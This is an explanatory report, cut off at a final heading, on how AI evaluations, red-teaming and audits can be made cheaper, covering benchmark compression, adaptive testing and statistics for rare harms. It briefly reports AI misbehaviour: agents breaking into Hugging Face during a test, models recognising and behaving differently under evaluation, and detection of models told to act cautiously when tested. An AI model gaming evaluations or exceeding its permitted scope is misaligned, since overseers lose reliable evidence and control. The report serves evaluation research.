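# Which parts of AI evaluations and red-teaming can be scaled down without losing protective value

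## What evaluations, red-teaming and audits do, and where their costs lie

AI developers, outside specialists and government institutes test AI models before and after release. They look for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or planning a biological attack, and for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody asked for. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to make a model or its safeguards fail. An audit is an examination of a model or the company behind it, often by outsiders, that ends in a judgement other people can rely on.

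Full versions of these tests are slow and expensive, so testers cut them down by asking fewer questions, using less computing power or shortening the auditors' visit. Some of these cuts do no harm, but others remove the part of the test that was protecting people, and the test report may look much the same in both cases.

### What each kind of test takes in and produces

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. Testers give it exam questions or practical tasks and score the results, often using a fixed set (a benchmark) so that they can compare models. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risk, ran one on an OpenAI model and describes it in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The launch candidate beat every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. A "railfree" variant also found a way past certain systems that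 screen orders for synthetic DNA, though the method would have been inconvenient in practice for a malicious actor.

A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it can choose how to act. Testers put the model in a realistic situation and count how often it oversteps its limits. OpenAI ran several such evaluations on GPT-6 Astra, including a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, and found that it was better than its predecessor at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope.

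Red-teaming tests a model by attacking it. OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse) from earlier testing periods, then against its newest automated attackers. This kind of exercise produces a list of attacks that work and, usually, an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that red-teaming can reveal previously unknown weaknesses, and that results from human testers vary with their expertise and even their mood.

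Audits cover more than the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that combines measurement with verification, which means checking whether a specific claim by the company is true. Auditors may query the model, read internal documents and interview staff. The paper cites as an early example the review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised external audits yet exist for the safety frameworks that developers have published.

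### The chain from test to protection

A test's protective value is how much it lowers the chance of harm. For a test to do this, it must include the flawed model under conditions where the flaw matters, the results must show the flaw, the finding must reach decision-makers before they decide, and they must act on it.

The chance that a test stops a given problem is *m* × *d* × *r* × *a*, where *m* is the probability that the test meets the problem, *d* that it detects it, *r* that the finding is reported in time, and *a* that someone acts on it, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. If every step has a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.66, and halving any one probability halves the product. Money spent on better detection is wasted if the report arrives after the launch, and a test whose findings nobody acts on could be dropped without making anyone less safe.

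Each link has failed, or come close to failing, in practice. Meeting fails when testers look in the wrong place. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Brundage and colleagues describe a related problem. Because a company runs many models at once, an audit can be right about the flagship but leave a riskier internal version unexamined.

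Evaluations can fail to detect problems even when they test the right model, because the model may recognize that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that when Apollo Research tested Claude 4.6, the model remarked so often that it was in a test that Apollo said its evaluations could not give reliable evidence of alignment, that is, of whether the model's aims match what its developers intend.

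NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio agreed to five business days for testing Astra before release, narrowed the scope of its work to fit, and then got four. According to AEF-1, the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs 20 or more.

Acting on results is the link with the most encouraging record. The International AI Safety Report says that several developers added safeguards as a precaution in 2025, after new models triggered early warnings or developers could not rule out a dangerous level of ability. Brundage and colleagues credit testing by the British and American government institutes with finding problems that developers fixed before release.

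### Where the money goes

Most public cost figures are for capability benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or under $2 a run. The same article puts the cost of one PaperBench evaluation, in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, at about $9,500.

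Harder tasks cost more. *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of translating advanced mathematics into computer-checkable form, cost $125,606 for 3,069 runs, or about $41 each. Failed runs accounted for 62% of that cost, and tasks that at most one of the nine models could solve accounted for 52%. Cutting those tasks would save about half the money, but a new ability would first appear on them.

Testers have seven main levers for bringing such bills down:

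- The number of items, meaning the questions or tasks in the test. Each one costs money to write, run and grade.
- The number of trials per item. Models do not behave identically from one run to the next, so a careful tester repeats each task. Eight repeats would take the leaderboard's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.
- The token budget, which caps how much text a model may read and write on one task before the tester stops it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) puts the usual budget at 16,000 to 64,000 output tokens on one well-known exam and a million total tokens on a hard mathematics test. In 69% of the published set-ups it surveyed, the limit went unstated.
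- The attacker's skill and time. Weeks of an expert's attention cost far more than a fixed list of old jailbreaks.
- The auditor's access and time. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and relies mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor can query the model but not look inside. The next takes months and adds partial access to internals, more documents and wider staff interviews. Above that come engagements of several years with white-box access, where auditors can inspect the model's internals, and finally continuous checks strong enough to expose deliberate deception. Neither of the top two is yet feasible.
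- Graders and realism. On PaperBench, a small model grades one paper for $66, while a stronger one would charge about $830. Cheaper still is to ask a model what it would do instead of watching it act, but *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that the answers are a poor substitute.
- How often testers run the full version. They can repeat it after every update, once before launch, or only when a cheap screening test raises concern. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems.

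### No loss, partial loss and reversal

Laboratories, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same models on the same benchmarks, because earlier testers published only a single score and kept the detailed records private. Sharing those records would save money without weakening any test.

More often, making an evaluation cheaper loses some of the information it provides. OpenAI made a reduced version of PaperBench that grades only the code an agent writes, without running it, which cuts the cost from about $9,500 to about $4,200. The reduced version can still show that an agent writes plausible research code, but not whether the code works.

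The worst outcome of scaling down a test is reversal, in which the reduced version leaves people worse off than no test at all. This happens through false assurance, when a developer takes more confidence from a clean result than the weak test can support. Suppose that one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and that a developer with no test would release every model with precautions that stop 80% of the harm. Harm then follows 2% of releases. If the developer instead has a test that catches half of the flaws, it fixes those and drops the precautions after a clean result. The models with missed flaws are then released without precautions, and harm follows 5% of releases.

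A test that caught 90% of flaws would have brought the figure down to 1%. On these assumptions, the test does net harm whenever its sensitivity (the share of real problems it detects) is lower than the share of harm the abandoned precautions would have prevented. If the developer had kept the precautions after a clean result, even the weak test would have cut harm to 1%. The danger of scaling back a test therefore depends partly on which precautions developers drop after a clean result.

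*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that in AI, results valid for a narrow setting are treated as evidence of general safety, and benchmark scores become the working justification for release. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes a precedent in medicine, where early drug approvals treated the absence of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety, and thalidomide was among the failures that followed. The same paper rejects the conclusion that safety tests are nearly worthless, and recommends that testers work out beforehand which claims a test of a given size could support.

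These warnings rest on argument and historical analogy, so they show that reversal is possible but not how often it happens. One partial remedy, which costs almost nothing, is for evaluators to disclose when their access was too limited for an adequate assessment. SecureBio has committed to doing this in its public reports, and Apollo Research did so for its own results on Claude.

### Why a matching average is weak evidence

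Designers of reduced benchmarks usually defend them by showing that they rank models in nearly the same order as the full version, or give nearly the same average score. That may be enough for picking the best model, but it doesn't establish protective value, because a score is at best a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability results show what a model can do but cannot express risk on their own.

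Average scores can also hide the loss of important test items. For example, a test might have 1,000 items, ten of which probe for one rare and severe failure. If a model passes 940 of the other 990 items and only two of the ten, its average is 94.2%. Without the ten, its average is 94.9%. Few people would notice the difference, but the test could no longer detect the most important failure.

The number of tests in a suite reveals little about how many abilities it covers. Google DeepMind had argued that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue goals of its own behind its developers' backs. Its evidence included 11 tests of situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that nine of the 11 tested whether the model notices that it cannot finish a task without changing a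 configuration file, while the other two each tested something else. Deleting those two would lose two of the three abilities covered, though most of the suite would remain and the average score might barely change. Deleting eight of the nine near-duplicates would save far more testing and lose much less coverage, even if the average score jumped.

Refusals can distort a score too. In a pre-release report, SecureBio found that two models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some biology sets but did better than the other models on the questions they answered. Counting each refusal as a wrong answer would make their average scores understate their biology knowledge.

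Release decisions often depend on whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A few of the hardest tasks may be enough to show whether it can. A better test of a reduced evaluation is therefore whether it catches the same problems as the full one, early enough to lead to the same decision.

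### Who wants cheaper tests, and who fears them

Small research groups want scaled-down evaluations because they are running out of money. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that testing some models on a single popular coding benchmark now costs thousands of dollars, and that rising prices are especially hard on academics. Public bodies face limits too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published notes from a discussion among evaluators, which start from the fact that money, people and time are limited. Developers are under pressure largely because of their release schedules. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 but, in some cases, less than a week testing later models.

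The effect of a cheaper, reduced evaluation depends on who runs it. It lets a university group that could never afford the full version run a test, which gives the public an independent check. But a developer that could afford the full version tests less if it runs the reduced one instead. Brundage and colleagues accept lighter audits where an error would do limited damage, but they also describe commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early.

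Outside evaluators are the most worried. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the companies' bargaining power and called for laws requiring outside evaluations and specifying how extensive they must be.

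*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) reports that thorough evaluation costs millions of dollars a year, while the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 annually. An ability that only an expensive test can reveal today may soon be cheap for many users, so a developer or government that skips that test loses time to prepare.

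## Using fewer test questions

The simplest way to shorten an evaluation is to ask fewer questions, which researchers call benchmark compression. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on the method and cites evidence from several widely used benchmarks that fewer than 20% of the questions give results close to those of the full set. The protective value of the shorter test depends on which questions the tester drops and how much the next model differs from earlier ones.

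### Why questions overlap

If every model that passes question A also passes question B, and every model that fails A also fails B, asking both takes twice as much work as asking one and adds nothing to a comparison between models. Real questions rarely match this exactly, but their results overlap a great deal.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors at UK AISI, collected the answers of 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with a total of 5,255 items. Three underlying traits explained 77% of the variation between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and a trait the paper labels contextual harm. Two of the benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and models' results on them had a correlation of 0.89.

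Whole benchmarks overlap as well. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. Scores on five benchmarks predicted a model's other scores with a median error of about 4 points. The median error was 4.8 points for 27 models newer than the data used to predict their scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails, which a predicted score cannot.

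### Drawing items at random

A tester who knows nothing about the items can draw some at random and report the average. Statistical theory gives the likely error. If a model would pass a share *p* of all the items and the tester draws *n* of them, the standard error (the typical distance between the sample's score and the true one) is about:

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

At a true pass rate of 90%, the standard error is √(0.09/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, with 1,000 random items and 3 points with 100. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true rate, so the 100-item score would usually fall between 84% and 96%, and the 1,000-item score between 88% and 92%.

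Under this formula, halving the error takes four times as many items, so each equal reduction in error takes more items than the one before. The size of the full benchmark barely matters, provided it is much larger than the sample. For example, 100 random items give about the same precision whether they come from a benchmark of 2,000 or 20,000.

Comparisons between models are less precise than single scores. If two models that score near 90% each answer a separate random sample of 100 items, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.2 points. Giving both models the same items usually reduces this error, because an unusually hard sample then lowers both scores.

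### Choosing representative items

Past models' answers can help a tester choose better questions. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) used 100 selected questions to estimate scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,000 questions on many subjects. The average error was under 2%.

One common method starts with a table of which past models passed which questions. A program groups the questions that the same models tended to pass or fail, then keeps the question nearest the centre of each group. Each kept question counts in proportion to the size of its group, so one that represents 280 of 14,000 questions contributes 2% of the final score.

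The groups can be very uneven. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) used one such method, Anchor Points, to select 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Almost half of the groups held a single item, while the largest tenth held half the benchmark, so about 100 answers represented half of the questions.

### Letting each answer choose the next question

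Adaptive testing gives different models different questions. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from human exams, which assigns each model an ability, *θ*, and each item a difficulty, *b*. In the two-parameter version, an item also has a discrimination, *a*, which measures how sharply it separates abler models from less able ones. The probability that a model passes an item is then:

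*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing it. In a safety benchmark, "ability" means a tendency to behave safely, and a difficult item is one that even fairly safe models fail. The one-parameter version gives every item the same *a*, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that *a* varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark they studied, so they used the two-parameter version.

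The tester first estimates *a* and *b* for every item from past models' answers. The test itself is a loop:

1. Start with a guess at the new model's ability, usually the average, *θ* = 0.
2. For each unused item, calculate its information, *a*²*P*(1 − *P*), and ask the item with the most.
3. Grade the answer and update *θ*: up after a pass, down after a fail.
4. Repeat until the item budget runs out or the estimate is precise enough.

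The term *P*(1 − *P*) is largest when *P* is 0.5, so the rule favours questions whose outcome is hard to predict. The *a*² term favours questions that separate models sharply. In this invented example with three items, the test opens with B, which has the most information at *θ* = 0:

| Item | *a* | *b* | Information at the start (*θ* = 0) | If the model passes B (*θ* ≈ 0.75) | If the model fails B (*θ* ≈ −0.32) |
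|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.79 | already asked | already asked |
| C | 2 | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

A model that passes B gets the harder item C next, while one that fails gets A. (The updated abilities are calculated by assuming, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues do, that models' abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.) The tester converts the final ability estimate into a predicted score on the full benchmark.

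Adaptive tests have drawbacks that the number of questions doesn't reflect. Someone must first run many models on the full benchmark, unless public results exist. Ling and colleagues point out that asking questions in sequence takes longer than running them all at once, and that results are harder to compare when models answer different questions.

### Results on safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated the item values from a random three-quarters of their models, tried the short tests on the rest, and repeated this 20 times. Ten adaptively chosen items were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. The error was 18 to 34% lower than with ten random items, and the resulting model rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full tests. HarmBench had 296 usable items and OR-Bench-Hard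 had 1,318, so using ten reduced the number of items by 97 to 99%.

The advantage over random sampling shrank quickly as the number of items grew. It was 4 to 21% at 25 items, and at 50 items random sampling did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Using 50 items would still cut OR-Bench-Hard by 96%. Much of the saving therefore comes from overlap between questions, which random sampling also benefits from.

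*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, ICML 2026) tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks, aiming for rankings that correlated at least 0.90 with those from the full benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts, six adaptively chosen prompts reached 0.91, a 99.9% reduction in prompts, while six random prompts reached only 0.73. With 38 prompts, the two methods were almost level. On three other benchmarks, adaptive testing reduced the number of prompts needed by 80 to 95%.

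On the remaining two benchmarks, however, random items worked better than adaptive ones. The advantage was slight on HarmBench, where both methods used 17 items. On SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions, the ranking from adaptive testing had reached only 0.82 after 3,000 items, whereas about 556 random items were enough to reach 0.90.

Both studies tried their short tests on models picked at random from the same pool that supplied the item values, so the results apply to new models that resemble the old ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that the items may not stay informative for future models, and their pool includes no Anthropic models later than version 4.5.

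### Failure on stronger models

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested what happens when the new model is better than its predecessors. It compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, usually with 50 items per model. One experiment drew the past and new models at random from the same pool, while the other used the worst-performing half as the past models and the best 30% as the new ones.

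Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, repeated the comparison in May 2026 on seven benchmarks. They kept 10% of the items and used 30 past models. The table gives the average error of the predicted score in percentage points:

| Method | Zhang: similar models | Zhang: stronger models | Bowyer: similar models | Bowyer: stronger models |
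|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random samples, with a formula fitted to past models | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Bowyer and colleagues' own method | – | – | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Item response theory combined with representative items | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Random sample with a statistical correction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

The methods that did best on similar models did far worse on stronger ones. The correlation with the true ranking also fell from 0.95 to 0.65 for Bowyer and colleagues' own method, while it stayed near 0.88 for a plain random sample.

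A likely reason is that the formulas for predicting scores from answers were fitted to weak models. If nearly all of those models failed an item, their answers provide little evidence of how useful it is for prediction, yet such items may be the ones that distinguish a strong model. Even on models similar to those used for fitting, Bowyer and colleagues' method tended to underestimate the scores of the best performers. In a test for dangerous abilities, underestimation is the worse error because it makes a model look less capable than it is.

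A model's greater strength seems to affect the accuracy of short tests more than an unfamiliar developer does. When Bowyer and colleagues left a model family out of the past data, their method's average error stayed at about 1.5 points. They advise against using such tests on models much better or much worse than those used to design them.

*Zipbench* (2026) reports a milder result. Its short tests, built from the lower-scoring 75% of models, predicted the scores of stronger models with an average error of 3.2 points, only slightly worse than when stronger models were used to predict weaker ones. However, the paper compares its method with five other selection methods but not with a plain random sample, which is the comparison that matters here. The models used to build its tests also covered more of the score range than the bottom half that Zhang and colleagues used.

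### A correction that helps a little

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (last row of the table) was the only method that beat a random sample on stronger models in both studies. It corrects for a sample that happens to contain too many easy or hard items.

The tester draws *n* of the benchmark's *N* items at random and runs the new model on them. A program then learns to predict the new model's result on each item from the past models' results on that item. The corrected estimate is:

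sample score + ((*N* − *n*) / *N*) × (average prediction on untested items − average prediction on tested items)

Suppose a model passes 80% of 50 items from a benchmark of 1,000. The program predicts a pass rate of 78% on those 50 items but 84% on the other 950, which suggests the sample was harder than average. The correction multiplies this 6-point gap by 0.95, the share of items not tested, and adds the resulting 5.7 points to the 80% for an estimate of 85.7%.

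Because the questions are chosen at random, bad predictions do not bias the estimate. If past models' results do not help predict the new model's, the estimate will be no more accurate than a plain average, but not much worse.

Zhang and colleagues found that the correction helped modestly on stronger models, reducing the error by 12.6% with 50 items and by 2.3% with 200. Using more random items worked better. The average error was 3.1 points for 100 random items without the correction, compared with 4.0 for 50 items with it. They also state that doubling the random sample beats every method on similar models, but their own averages contradict this, with an error of 3.3 points for 100 random items and 2.7 for the best method with 50.

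### Telling close models apart

A short test can rank a large group of models fairly well while misordering many pairs of models with similar scores. Yauney and colleagues measured how far apart two models must score on the full benchmark for the short version to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time.

With ten questions, no selection method could reliably rank two models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, or less than 6 points apart on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. With about 250 questions, the smallest gap at which models could be reliably ranked fell to 2 points or less on the larger benchmarks, but at that size random sampling was competitive with the selection methods.

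Successive versions of a model often have similar scores. Among 32 models of similar size, 51% of pairs differed by no more than 5 points on MMLU-Pro, too little for a 25-question test to rank them reliably. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs within 2 points of each other.

Several short versions of a test can agree and still rank models incorrectly, so their agreement is a poor check on accuracy. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) describes short versions of one benchmark that ranked models in much the same order as one another, but their rankings had a correlation of only 0.82 with the full benchmark's.

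### The item that exposes a harm

The selection methods above tend to discard the rare items that expose a harm, a loss that a matching score or ranking can hide.

Before their analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items that no model had answered or that every model had answered alike, which reduced the total from 5,255 to 5,067. This is harmless for comparing those models, since an item on which they all agree cannot distinguish them. But if every past model refused to help with a particular attack, the item testing it would still be useful for detecting a new model that complies.

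The adaptive rule has the same effect on the remaining items. If the estimated chance of a safe answer is 99.9%, *P*(1 − *P*) is 0.001, compared with 0.25 for an item with even odds. The test will almost never select such an item unless its discrimination is extremely high. A model that is generally safe but has one unusual weakness could therefore complete the test without being given the question that would reveal it.

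The six-item test ranked models very well, but AIR-Bench's prompts span 314 categories of risk. If each prompt belongs to one category, the test leaves at least 308 categories untested for any given model.

Random sampling can also miss severe failures. In the earlier example of a 1,000-item test with ten items on one severe failure, a random sample of 100 would include one of the ten on average, but it would miss all of them about 35% of the time. Even a sample that includes one gives little evidence about failures that occur only once in many attempts, because detecting those depends on the number of trials.

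One remedy is to keep all ten critical items and draw 90 of the other 990 at random. The tester reports the critical items separately, and can still estimate the full score by weighting the average score on the critical items at 1% and the average on the random items at 99%. The test is no longer than before and always includes the critical items. This protects only against harms that someone has marked as critical, so occasionally running the full set is still useful for finding others.

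### Uses that the evidence supports

Short tests suit frequent checks during development, when a team compares many versions of a model with one another and with known predecessors. The selection methods work best here because the new versions resemble the models used to build the test. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend item response theory for benchmarks that testers will reuse many times, because the setup work is then spread over many runs. For a single evaluation, or a benchmark with few items, they suggest that running the full set may be better.

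Small test sets also suit rough comparisons. A few dozen well-chosen questions may be enough to tell whether one model is ten points better than another. Work by Yauney and colleagues suggests that detecting a gap of about 2 points takes at least 250 questions, and more when the models are very similar.

Short tests also look promising for detecting changes in a model already in use. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-item test could distinguish 99.5% of 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. They also instructed models to be extra cautious when under evaluation, and used two checks to detect this. One looked for odd patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, and the other compared the model's estimated ability with its earlier record. Together, the checks caught 94 to 97% of these runs. However, the models were following a prompt, and a model trained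 to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

The evidence for using fewer questions is weakest when a model stronger than its predecessors is first assessed. In that case, a random sample of several hundred questions is safer than a small selected set, and the statistical correction is worth adding if past models' answers are already available. The test should still include every critical question.

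Cutting test questions needs particular care when a release decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a developer requires a model to refuse at least 90% of harmful requests, and the true rate is 87%. With 100 randomly chosen requests, the model would still pass nearly one time in four. With 1,000, it would pass less than 1% of the time.

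## Using fewer trials when the harm is rare

A few hundred requests can show whether a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, but many of the harms that most worry developers occur far less often than once in ten requests. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a failure rate of one in a million will still fail about once a day if it answers a million queries a day. A test for such a rare harm will usually end without a failure, so the tester has to work out how much evidence of safety that result provides.

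### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of trials, where a trial is one run of the model on one task. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, testers rule out every failure rate at which a clean result would happen less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left is the one that satisfies:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean trials, is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Bandana Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

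AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a test runs each prompt once and sees no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/520, or 0.58%. With half as many trials, the bound doubles to 1.15%. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total to rule out the same rate.

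The same formula gives the chance that a flawed model gets through a test without failing once:

| True failure rate | 260 trials | 520 trials | 30,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.3% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.1% | 59.4% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.4% | 94.9% | 5.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 74.1% |

Halving the test from 520 trials to 260 lowers its chance of detecting a one-in-1,000 harm from 41% to 23%. For a one-in-10,000 harm, the chance falls from 5% to 3%. The cut loses little for the rarer harm, because the full test already missed 19 in 20 models with that flaw. The larger risk is that someone treats a clean result from either test as reassuring.

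### How far a clean result should change a belief

Decision-makers often want to know which of two possibilities is more likely, for example whether new safety training has halved a model's failure rate. Kaur compares a model that fails at rate *p* with one that fails at half that rate. Each clean trial is slightly more likely under the lower rate, so *n* clean trials multiply the odds of the higher rate by:

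((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))^*n*

Dividing those odds by a factor *F* takes about 2 ln(*F*)/*p* clean trials. Kaur's exact figures are:

| What the clean result must achieve | Trials at a 1% harm rate | Trials at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the odds of the higher rate by 2 | 138 | 13,862 |
| Keep the chance that a model with the higher rate passes below 5% | 299 | 29,956 |
| Divide the odds by 10 | 458 | 46,049 |
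| Divide the odds by 100 | 915 | 92,097 |

The second row is the rule of three in reverse. If a tester starts with even odds, 458 clean trials reduce the probability that the rate is 1% from 50% to about 9%. The right factor depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as a needless delay needs the factor in the last row.

A test of 520 trials can therefore provide good evidence about a 1% harm but almost none about a harm that occurs once in 10,000 trials. For the rarer harm, a test with no failures lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while a single failure nearly doubles them. For rates below about one in 72,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure cannot halve the odds. Kaur argues that for harms this rare, evaluators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

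A test that better distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones can replace thousands of trials. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, equally strong evidence about a one-in-1,000 harm would take about 4,400 trials in which the harm never occurs.

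Suppose another campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but also 85% of safe ones. When this campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of only 1.5, and five such failures in a row provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. These success rates are Kaur's hypothetical examples. To measure real ones, testers would have to run each campaign on models they already know to be safe or unsafe. Kaur found that laboratories often build unsafe models for comparison but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

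### When trials are not independent

All these sample sizes assume that trials are independent, meaning that for a model with a given failure rate, the result of one trial doesn't help predict the next. Real tests often break this assumption because many of their prompts come from the same template. A model that handles one of these prompts safely will probably handle the others safely too.

Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 trials then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, so the rule-of-three bound rises from 0.58% to roughly 2%.

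Sampling several responses to the same prompt raises a similar problem. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampling five responses to each, and reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur points out that because Anthropic counted prompts rather than the 1,640 responses, readers cannot work out the failure rate per response, which is what matters to users.

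Repeated trials can amount to a single trial. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Depth, Not Breadth* that some of their sets of 100 attempts had sent the same prompt to a model with its randomness switched off. Each stored response looked normal, so inspecting them one by one would not have revealed the mistake. The researchers recommend counting the distinct responses, which takes almost no effort.

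Attempts by an expert who learns from each reply are not independent either, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains. Evaluation awareness can also make all the trials in a test dependent. If a model recognises the test and behaves well throughout as a result, thousands of clean trials may all have that single cause.

Even independent trials support a bound only for the kind of request the tester sampled. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

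### Asking the same question thousands of times

Most safety benchmarks spread their trials over many requests instead of repeating each request many times, so they can miss harmful responses that a model gives only occasionally. Angell and colleagues sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it responded once to each. When it responded 10,000 times to each, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant model, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

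Sampling 10,000 responses per request takes too much compute for routine use, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut using importance sampling. They alter the model's internals to make a version that gives harmful responses more often, then weight each response by how likely the original model is to produce it compared with the altered version. A harmful response that the altered version is 1,000 times more likely to produce counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, but it requires access to the model's internals.

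*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a rare behaviour occurs, using only black-box access to the model. The method treats a rare event as a chain of more common ones. If one prompt in ten produces a mildly bad response, and one in ten of those produces a worse one, four such steps give a rate of one in 10,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. However, the paper tested it only on overlong and repetitive responses. Because a program generated the prompts, the rates are useful for comparing models but do not show how often real users would see the behaviour.

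### Forecasting the most dangerous query

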